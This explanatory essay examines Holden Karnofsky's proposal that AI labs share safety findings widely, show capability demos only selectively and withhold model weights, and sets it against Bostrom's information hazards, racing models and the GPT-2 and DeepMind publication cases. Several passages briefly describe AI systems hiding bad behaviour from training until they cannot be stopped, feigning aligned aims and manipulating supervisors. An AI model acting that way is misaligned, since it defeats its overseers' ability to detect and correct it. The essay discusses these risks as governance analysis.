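# Selective information sharing as a norm for AI labs

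## What does Karnofsky ask AI labs to share, and what to withhold?

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky proposed selective information sharing as a norm for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. A lab that follows it decides case by case what to tell everyone, what to tell only trusted parties, and what to tell no one. He proposed the norm as one part of a plan for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

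Karnofsky came to AI through philanthropy. He cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has directed more than $4 billion in grants. He led the foundation for seven years and sat on OpenAI's board for four of them, according to his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

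### A race through a minefield

Karnofsky proposes the norm as part of his answer to what he calls the deployment problem, the question of when and how a developer should build and release powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to building it. *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares developers to people racing across a minefield. Each hopes to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Waiting is also risky, because someone less careful may build the dangerous system first.

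This picture fits only if several things are true. Transformative AI, which for Karnofsky means roughly AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology, has to be possible fairly soon. In 2022 he wrote about it arriving this century, and two months later he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 10% or more. There must also be a serious risk that such systems will be misaligned, and making them safe must take extra effort. Finally, the danger must be hard to measure. Developers can penalise an AI system for behaving badly in training, but the penalty may teach it to hide the behaviour until people can no longer stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem. It is hard to know how people will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it. This matters for information sharing because labs would not need to demonstrate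 the danger if anyone could easily see it.

Karnofsky distinguishes cautious actors, the developers and governments that take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, from incautious actors, which do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together have enough power to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He therefore does not tell cautious labs to give up building AI, because incautious actors would then probably have the most powerful systems. But containment requires a lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and a rival can shorten it by reading papers, watching demonstrations or stealing the finished system. Karnofsky proposes selective information sharing to keep incautious actors from catching up. It is one of his six proposed measures, alongside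 alignment research, testing for danger, avoiding races, global monitoring and the prompt use of safe AI for defence.

### What goes to everyone, to some and to no one

Karnofsky wants labs to widely share technical insights about reducing misalignment. He thinks they should be selective about who sees demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI systems might be. They should withhold from everyone the material that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system. His short summary gives specific code as an example of this material, but his main concern is model weights, the numbers produced by training. The code that trains a model may be fairly simple and worth little by itself. Training is expensive, but someone who has the weights needs little else to run a copy of the model at relatively low cost.

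Karnofsky's case for giving safety techniques away follows from the minefield analogy: if one mine can kill everybody, a lab benefits when its competitors step carefully, including competitors it distrusts. He sees reason to withhold news of what the best systems can do, especially when the abilities are impressive, because it could spur incautious actors to race harder and show them which abilities to aim for. Weights need protection because someone who steals them has in effect stolen the AI system, and the thief could be much less cautious than the builder. He has state cyberwarfare programmes in mind. An ordinary company has commercial reasons to keep out ordinary hackers, but usually not to withstand a well-resourced government, so he does not expect the market to supply enough security.

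The argument for protecting weights is much stronger than the argument for withholding news of results. Anyone who steals the weights gets a working system, which undoes any restraint its developer exercised. The second argument depends on how rivals react. Karnofsky says they could speed up after seeing a competitor's results, but he gives no case of a developer that did.

He also conceded that the categories overlap, since dual-use information may help both to make AI safer and to make it more powerful or more harmful. He expected many hard judgement calls and thought labs should start practising them early. They could build internal processes for deciding what to publish, instead of publishing everything, as a university tends to, or nothing, as a secretive firm does. He predicted that the first attempts would often be clumsy and go wrong.

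### Magma and IAIA

The minefield post condenses a longer analysis from the same year, which works through an imagined case. Magma is a major AI company with good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable, and it can use that time to make its systems safer. Magma has to weigh "action risk", the risk that its own system turns out to be misaligned, against "inaction risk", the risk that it holds back and a less careful developer goes ahead.

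The scenario includes Magma and IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI, and censures or tries to shut down dangerous ones. It also presses companies to protect their secrets and share information sensibly, and it collects lessons from many labs and passes them on.

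Karnofsky argues that Magma should treat some of what it learns as a public good. This includes evidence about the size of the risk, such as demonstrations of AI systems exploiting security holes or manipulating their supervisors, and cases where a system failed to exploit a hole when people expected it to. Magma should also publish methods for reducing misalignment and fixing security holes, and offer training and briefings. Even incautious actors should receive some of this, because a developer that learns where misalignment tends to come from may change how it trains its own models.

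Dual-use information is harder to classify, and Karnofsky goes further on it in the longer analysis than in the minefield post. He expects that knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI will often also be knowledge of how to produce powerful AI, and that evidence about the size of the risk will often also be evidence about how powerful AI is becoming. He proposes that Magma and IAIA sometimes share such information with other cautious labs without making it public, after looking at the particular case, which means that trusted parties can include competitors. Agreements between labs, including mergers, would make this easier, although he notes that companies would have to design them carefully to comply with antitrust law.

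Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came up in 80,000 Hours' interview with Karnofsky, is a real example of the first overlap. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began partly as a way to make AI less likely to do things its developers did not intend, and it has spread throughout the industry. Karnofsky said some people take that success as a sign that the technique was never really about safety and is a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful. A lab applying his norm would have had to classify the technique before anyone knew how this argument would turn out.

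He wanted labs to begin building three capacities at once, none of which he thought they would acquire by default:

- extremely strong information security, probably with people employed to attack the lab's own defences;
- legal frameworks for sharing information with trusted parties, competitors included, but not with the general public;
- internal limits on how far news of new capabilities spreads, especially when they are exciting enough to create hype and draw in incautious actors.

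Karnofsky acknowledges that he leaves open how to tell which labs are cautious. His working description is that cautious labs are more likely to make major efforts to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, so a lab applying it has to predict how its own competitors will behave. He warns that a developer deciding whether to deploy its system will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than other people's. The same bias would affect labs deciding whom to trust with a secret. The problem does not arise in the Magma story because Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both good actors and regard each other as such. If they trusted each other less, he writes, Magma might keep more to the steps that do not need IAIA's cooperation.

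### Fewer demos, fewer breakthrough papers

*What AI companies can do today to help* (February 2023) gives Karnofsky's practical advice for labs. Much of it concerns what they should keep to themselves, though the post does not use the phrase "selective information sharing". His default view was that the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab puts out, the better.

His reason had shifted a little, from the worry in the minefield post that particular rivals would catch up to a worry that the whole field would speed up. Alignment research, safety standards and strong security were all at an early stage, and he thought too much money arriving too fast would produce many incautious companies racing to build transformative AI. On this view, a lab's silence has some value even if the lab has no lead to protect, because it gives everyone more time. But labs need publicity to recruit staff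 and raise funds, and Karnofsky wanted careful labs to stay capable of building the most advanced systems. He called the trade-offs tricky and described his opposition to hype as a best guess.

Karnofsky addressed two objections. One was that it was already too late to avoid hype, given the attention and investment AI was attracting. He replied that people soon move on to the next story, that many surprises were still to come because there was much AI could not yet do, and that investment had plenty of room to rise. He was right about investment, but the public has not moved on from AI, so that part of his reply now looks weak.

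Other people argued that hype is useful because it helps society understand what is coming. Karnofsky answered that hype gives a skewed picture, because the key risks are hard to grasp, while people can easily see that AI is powerful and frightening and conclude that people like them should be the ones to build it. He hoped that AI misbehaviour would teach people more, but did not count on it, because he expected developers to find fixes that only appeared to work. He also had little hope that society could adapt to the risks as they arose, given how fast he expected change to come once AI was powerful. His reply to this second objection is better than his reply to the first, because it explains how more information could lead people to act more dangerously. But that is an empirical claim, and he gives no evidence for it.

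The post also gives examples of decisions that his publication process would cover, such as whether to publish the company's latest breakthrough, whether to release a product that might add to the hype, and which outside safety researchers should have access to its models, and how much. Labs already faced such decisions regularly, and he suggested that advisory boards or internal task forces should consider the effects on the world as well as on profits. He added that labs should choose employees and investors partly based on the risk that they might leak dangerous information.

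Karnofsky originally wrote that he mostly saw open-sourcing, meaning releasing a model so that anyone can run and modify it, as "negative (or at best neutral)" for the risks that concerned him most. In the milder current text on his blog, Cold Takes, he writes that he does not tend to think open-sourcing is highly beneficial for those risks, though it could be beneficial in other ways. His reasons in both versions are that open release can add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce, and that AI might eventually become more powerful than nuclear weapons, at which point giving everyone access as soon as possible would be the wrong policy.

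### Showing danger without advertising power

These pieces of advice are in tension, because Karnofsky wants labs to show the world that AI is dangerous without showing it that AI is powerful. In a later post, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, he wrote that one really convincing demonstration of something like deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims, could make a big difference to the case for standards and monitoring. Yet in February 2023 he had warned that the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the direct harms, such as misleading images, that companies restrict access to prevent. There is a smaller version of this tension in the minefield post, where he wants awareness of the dangers to spread widely but demonstrations of them to go only to selected people.

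A lab can ease the conflict by choosing demonstrations that give rivals little to copy. For example, an experiment in which a modest model deceives its supervisors is evidence of misalignment but doesn't help a rival much. This works less well when the danger is a capability, such as breaking into computer networks, because proving the danger means showing the impressive result. A lab can also choose its audience, as the norm suggests, but a demonstration shown only to cautious labs will mainly reach people who already take the risk seriously. The people who most need convincing do not yet take it seriously, which makes them incautious actors by Karnofsky's definition.

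Governments are a difficult case for selective sharing. In his longer 2022 analysis, Karnofsky wanted labs to build relationships with officials in advance, and to know how to raise the alarm without provoking a government into rushing to deploy AI before its rivals. In 2023 he thought labs should form such relationships but generally not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. When a reader objected that governments are better suited than corporations to handle the danger, Karnofsky saw some truth in this but replied that premature government involvement also had big downsides.

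### Karnofsky's ties to the labs and his later views

Karnofsky disclosed in the 2023 post that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. She is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Karnofsky joined Anthropic himself in early 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias completely legitimate and said people should judge his arguments rather than trust him. The stake is relevant here because a norm that lets careful labs keep secrets from careless ones is convenient for a lab that considers itself careful. Karnofsky had himself advised asking whether commercial motives alone could explain a decision that a company presents as benefiting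 humanity.

In the interview, Karnofsky repeated his earlier advice to share information, if anything more strongly. He argued that a leading lab can do good just by studying how its models behave, in tests and in actual use, and publishing what it finds, whatever its competitors do. He said companies should share much of what they are doing so that outsiders can put pressure on them. He doubted that more public statements about danger would achieve much, and he expects any sharp change in political will to come from new evidence about alignment or an incident that people can understand.

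Karnofsky's view of secrecy has changed more. He had long treated the theft of model weights as the central security problem, and he still considers it extremely important. But he now asks his listeners to imagine ten companies with similarly capable models, up to three of which have excellent protection against theft. That protection does little for safety, because a government that cannot steal from those companies will steal from another, so there is little benefit until all ten are secure. Protection against sabotage helps even when only some companies have it. If attackers have tampered with seven of the ten companies' models, the three reliable ones are still very valuable to the world. He has therefore been thinking about shifting the emphasis from keeping secrets (extreme confidentiality) to preventing hidden loyalties and other sabotage (extreme integrity).

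In the Magma story, Magma was at least six months ahead of everyone else, whereas the ten companies in the thought experiment are level, and secrecy helps a lab less when it has little lead to protect. Karnofsky also now thinks that many developers don't want to slow down, whatever the cautious ones do. Looking back, he said that people worried about safety were the first to notice certain things AI could do, but that others were probably not far behind. He dismissed the early controversy over withholding the weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by asking "who cares about GPT-2?" He doubted that a slowdown in those years would have helped much, since nobody was doing much with the extra time. He thinks a slowdown today would be more valuable because there is now far more useful safety work to do.

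By 2025 Karnofsky also regarded some of the labs' promises about protecting weights as unreasonable. He argued that a lone terrorist who wanted to make a biological weapon would probably find an easier way than stealing a model and running it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones.

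## Why might publishing true findings raise the risk?

Selective information sharing makes sense only if a true finding can do harm by spreading. The usual term for this risk is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He leaves aside false information, which can also do harm.

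A finding can be an information hazard even if nobody is ever harmed, because the definition requires only a risk. This makes the term easy to apply too broadly. Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests using the term "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to, for example, all biological research. A lab that described all its work as hazardous would be making the same mistake.

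### Bostrom's hazards in an AI lab

Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information is shared and by the kind of harm it can cause. One category based on form is the data hazard, which comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Model weights are the clearest example in AI.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. It may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing can be done. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on testing AI for dangerous abilities, repeats a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that one could be built. It also gives an AI example, in which a lab's test results alert competitors to its next product and they rush to release their own. An impressive demo can have the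 same effect even if the lab keeps its method secret. AI has also made hints more useful. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a security flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. A lab might do this by reporting which known attack worked best against its own models. A popular demo might draw money and talent to a technique that few people had noticed in the literature. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide something may conclude that it is worth having.

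Bostrom's other labels describe the harm. An enemy hazard is the risk that information strengthens an enemy or potential enemy, such as a hostile government that obtains a model good at breaking into computer networks. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that information helps a competitor, even one with no ill will, as when a rival lab reads about a cheaper way to train models and closes the gap. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities, regardless of who is competing. An example would be a published training method that brought every lab closer to systems nobody could control. The two classifications overlap, so model weights in the hands of a hostile state are both a data hazard and an enemy hazard.

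Karnofsky's tiers fit this scheme fairly well. The weights he would withhold from everyone are a data hazard, and the demos he would show selectively are idea or attention hazards. In 2023 he worried that hype would speed up the whole field, which is a development hazard. The fit is looser for competitiveness hazards, which Bostrom defines as a risk to the party that loses its advantage. A lab suffers that loss whenever a rival catches up, even if the rival is more careful. Karnofsky's argument gives the public a reason to mind only when the rival is careless.

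Bostrom also questions how large a lead secrecy can protect. Discussing military research, he suggests that leaks may speed up as the gap between two countries widens, and that a country may be able to keep only about one generation of weapons secret beyond its enemy's level. If so, a leader that races ahead would mostly speed up its enemy's progress too. It might do better to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to slow some of its research as well as withhold some of its papers.

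### Two opposed policies

These risks do not justify general secrecy. Bostrom writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its costs and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When action is needed, suppression is only one option. Researchers can do less research on certain questions. When the danger comes from people having only part of the information, the remedy may be to give them the rest. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning about insiders who benefit from secrecy.

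He ends with two opposed policies and does not choose between them. Society could decide more deliberately which fields of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede, and involve outsiders because scholars tend to favour their own fields. Or it could stay committed to free inquiry and accept that some truths will do damage. He thinks the strongest reason to stay committed may itself be an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and people who see others making convenient exceptions may stop following them. This is a drawback of Karnofsky's norm, which consists of making exceptions case by case.

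### How openness could tighten the race

Bostrom turned to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights promptly. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their latest work regularly, so he asks about making AI development even more open. He judges this by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get people empowered by AI to use it for the common good.

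Openness may speed up AI development. This is plausible when one lab decides to publish more, but less clear when a rule forces every lab to, since firms that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in research. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Openness may also help safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers would share much of their work anyway. But faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner to people alive today, and advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. Bostrom gives all of this little weight because he expects a bit more openness to change the pace only modestly.

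He gives more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then work near the frontier, and the leader has less room to be careful. Suppose engineers can build part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the system works, and they need six months to do it. A team in a close race that stops to do this work may lose the lead to one that doesn't. Similarly, if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a leader well ahead of its rivals could use the safe version for a while without losing its lead.

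Close competition also makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts this point but argues that having more independent powers makes global coordination harder, which could be disastrous if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since labs that share code may build the same flaw into all of them. He thinks the political effects of a tighter race are negative on balance for someone trying to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. He allows that a tighter race looks better to someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

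Finally, openness may bring in more outsiders, which Bostrom sees as a clear gain for control. Developers can fool themselves about their system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on the latter. Outside researchers can correct that bias, and may care more about safety as a public good. The argument could reverse for an unusually altruistic lab, because less conscientious outsiders would dilute its efforts. But Bostrom notes that most groups will probably see themselves as unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so a lab's belief in its own altruism is a poor reason to exclude outsiders.

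### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how publication can remove the option of pausing. Let *L* be a lab's lead in months, *S* the months of safety work it still needs, and *A* the months by which publishing a finding advances its rivals. The lab can pause for the safety work without losing its lead only if

*L* − *A* ≥ *S*.

Suppose a lab has a nine-month lead and needs six months for safety work. If publishing a finding advances its rivals by four months, the lead shrinks to five months and the lab can't finish in time. But *A* should count only the time that publication saves the rivals. If they would have found the idea themselves a month later, *A* is 1, and the lab keeps an eight-month lead, which is enough to pause for the safety work. The case for withholding a finding therefore depends heavily on how soon rivals would find it on their own.

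Small losses can add up, however. This lab can spare three months of its lead. Suppose it has four findings, and publishing each one would advance its rivals by another month. A committee that considered each paper separately would approve all four, and the lab would lose one month more than it can spare.

The number of rivals matters as well as their distance. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being reckless enough to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is reckless is 41% with five rivals (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real labs are not independent, since they hire from one another and respond to the same laws and investors. If they were either all reckless or all careful, the chance would stay at 10% however many there were. Bostrom likewise argues that a large enough pool of capable competitors probably contains at least one that would proceed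 without adequate safeguards.

### Which kinds of openness does Bostrom favour?

Bostrom's view of openness depends on what a lab shares. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, which should help projects whose aims many people find attractive. A lab that expects to share in a rival's success also has less reason to cut corners to beat it. He has doubts about sharing code and science, because it makes competitors more equal and the race closer.

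If dangerously advanced AI is still far off, whatever a lab publishes now would probably have spread by the time the race reaches its final stage, so early openness may do little harm. A lab could publish freely at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and Bostrom regards that guarantee as one of the main attractions of openness.

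*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, or expose sensitive information about strategic technology. Labs can limit these risks by publishing the evidence for a safety claim without the details needed to rebuild the system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure based on this principle and compares them to practice in medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and adverse events but keep their synthesis methods private. This works best for claims about a particular system. It is harder to apply this approach to a new alignment technique, because other labs can use the technique only if they know how it works.

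### Should rivals know how capable each other's systems are?

Bostrom has mixed views on openness about capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, even without any technical detail. His hesitation comes from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team can thus improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

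Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and capability ranges from 0 to 1.5. The model's formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if both know both. Armstrong and colleagues call the increase an information hazard. Almost all of the increase in this example comes from teams learning their own capability, which labs will do regardless of what their rivals publish. When the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, the risk can be lower if both teams know both capabilities than if each knows only its own.

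*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* narrows the result further with a later model. Teams that learn how capable their rivals are may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are likely to decide the race, and is safer otherwise.

The newest model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a reason to prefer openness about capabilities. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fear of the disaster can lead them both to go slowly, but only if each can respond when the other speeds up. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy a system, one of them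 can race unnoticed until then. If it hides its progress for six months, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, it gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed.

The models give different results mainly because they describe different situations. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose a level of safety for a single contest, so they have no slowdown to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time and can retaliate. None of the models is based on data about real labs, but together they weaken the case for hiding capabilities from competitors, especially if labs are trying to slow down together. Labs could also reveal their progress to an outside evaluator working inside the company, an option Fudenberg and Koh mention. That would be closer to Karnofsky's middle tier than to publication.

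### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more practical test for a single paper or line of research. It asks whether a finding would help people trying to misuse a technology more than it would help people trying to stop them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the paper after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, when people on both sides of the debate over that decision were borrowing ideas from computer security. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's foundation, helped fund their work.

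How much publishing a finding helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned it anyway and whether they can use it. The same is true for defenders, but they also need an effective defence to exist and to be cheap and easy to spread. For security, it is better not to publish a finding that attackers can use at once and defenders can do little about.

Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone" and point out that it depends on what is published. A scientific insight most helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code is more useful to weaker groups, since strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. If a lab publishes the insight and withholds only the code and weights, a careless, well-funded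 competitor may therefore be able to rebuild the rest.

Software flaws meet the conditions for disclosure unusually well. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Other fields meet these conditions less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better defenses against nuclear weapons.

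Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research often resembles these harder cases, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud works because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit like software. Software that detects AI-generated material helps only partly. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so their framework is not enough to decide whether a lab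 should publish.

Since then, disclosing software flaws has become riskier. Researchers commonly give a vendor up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they go public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that AI has invalidated the assumptions behind this practice, including that the person who found the flaw is probably the only one who knows of it. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reported that details of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, leaked in October 2026 while researchers were still racing to fix it, and that attempted attacks surged. AI researchers took their arguments for openness from software security, which now supports those arguments less well. But the same change also makes secrecy less effective, because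 an AI agent can reconstruct a secret from a rumour.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to disregard this possibility, though they accept that publishing a finding is less dangerous if attackers would discover it themselves. Each group could use the others as an excuse to publish, and the finding would come out even if all of them preferred to withhold it. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

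This rule is sound for a field as a whole, but it is harder to apply for a single lab whose competitors don't intend to follow it. In the invented example, if the rivals would learn the idea in a month only because another lab was about to publish it, holding the paper back would gain a month at most, and the lab would still give up the benefits of publishing. Its restraint is worth more if other labs are likely to copy it, so labs have a reason to agree on a norm before a difficult case comes up.

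### Malice and carelessness

The framework deals with deliberate misuse, whereas Karnofsky worries mainly about developers who might cause a catastrophe through carelessness. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the framework could also cover accidents, with negligent users in place of attackers. With accidents, though, the danger comes from a defect in the technology, which researchers can sometimes fix before they publish.

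Another difference favours sharing safety methods. A criminal has no use for advice on preventing harm, but a careless lab does not want a disaster and may adopt a safety technique that takes few resources and is easy to use. It is less likely to accept one that makes its system a hundred times slower. Careful labs would then still need a lead over careless ones, which publishing the technique would not give them.

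## Who decides what a lab withholds, and for whose benefit?

Under Karnofsky's norm, the lab decides what to withhold, and it also profits when its rivals know less. It can therefore keep a commercial secret and call it a safety measure. Outsiders will struggle to tell the difference, because they can't judge whether a paper is dangerous without reading it.

In his 2023 advice on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tests such claims by asking, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" His example is making a model behave as its users intend. A company needs to do that to sell the model, but it may not be enough to address the risks he worries about.

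Secrecy nearly always serves a lab's commercial interests. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models has a commercial reason to hide it from every competitor, careful or careless, so an honest lab and a dishonest one would withhold the same paper. A decision that goes against those interests, such as publishing a result that could lose the lab customers, is more informative. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that companies may act responsibly for good publicity or to keep their employees happy. He finds even this encouraging, because it means that enough people care about the risk to make caution profitable. A decision with a commercial motive can still be right, but it is poor evidence that the lab is cautious.

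Kantrowitz, whose warning about secrecy Bostrom quotes, was concerned with individuals more than firms. He wrote that "for many insiders access to classified information is the chief source of their power", and that it is unsurprising if they see publication as a danger to national security. People at a lab could likewise be sincere about their safety reasons and still be biased. But Kantrowitz did not want everything published. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a commentary on his 1989 essay, gives his definition of openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Voters deciding how to regulate AI need to know how models fail, but not the recipe for training them.

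Two more of Bostrom's categories help show whom a secret protects. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a competitor obtains a company's intellectual property. An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when embarrassing facts come out. Both harms fall on the company. Protecting intellectual property may also keep a capability insight from a careless developer, so that motive can coincide with Karnofsky's. Hiding an embarrassing result seldom has that benefit.

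### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI conducted an early trial of selective sharing with its language model GPT-2. It announced the model early in the year but at first released only the smallest of four versions. It released the others in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes a white paper in which OpenAI's researchers said they feared misuse of the larger models and wanted to learn from the smaller ones first. OpenAI also shared models with selected partners, and said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third version, could change its plan to release the largest.

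CSET reports that several other researchers replicated the work in whole or in part, and that one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would release his version in defiance of OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, trained their own version of the largest model and released its weights before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so they built a substitute called OpenWebText. Four years later, people were still downloading OpenWebText nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

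When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and accepted that motivated actors could replicate language models without its help. The lack of such evidence does not show that the delay was pointless, because GPT-2's text may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

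A wish for publicity explains this case better than commercial secrecy does, since OpenAI gave the model away within the year. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had staged the release of its own model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". By the standard of Karnofsky's later advice, OpenAI protected the weights but advertised what the model could do. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as a precedent. He said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because there might not be any.

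### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Later policies were more restrictive. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), notes Anthropic's statement that year that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. The paper also cites an interview in which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, spoke of the need to be careful with very powerful technologies and suggested that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. Both statements agree with what Karnofsky was recommending at the time, but both policies would also keep useful ideas from competitors.

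In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, which drew on accounts from seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini, Google's AI model, look bad compared with other models. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing for general use its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

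The embargo could serve safety or commercial purposes, since it keeps ideas from careless developers and all other competitors for six months. The scientists described the purpose as commercial. The reluctance to publish unflattering results about Gemini is harder to defend, because such results give a careless developer little to copy and help everyone else judge the model. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. There was good reason to wait until OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses if they gave attackers a way in, but not if the models merely did badly on some task.

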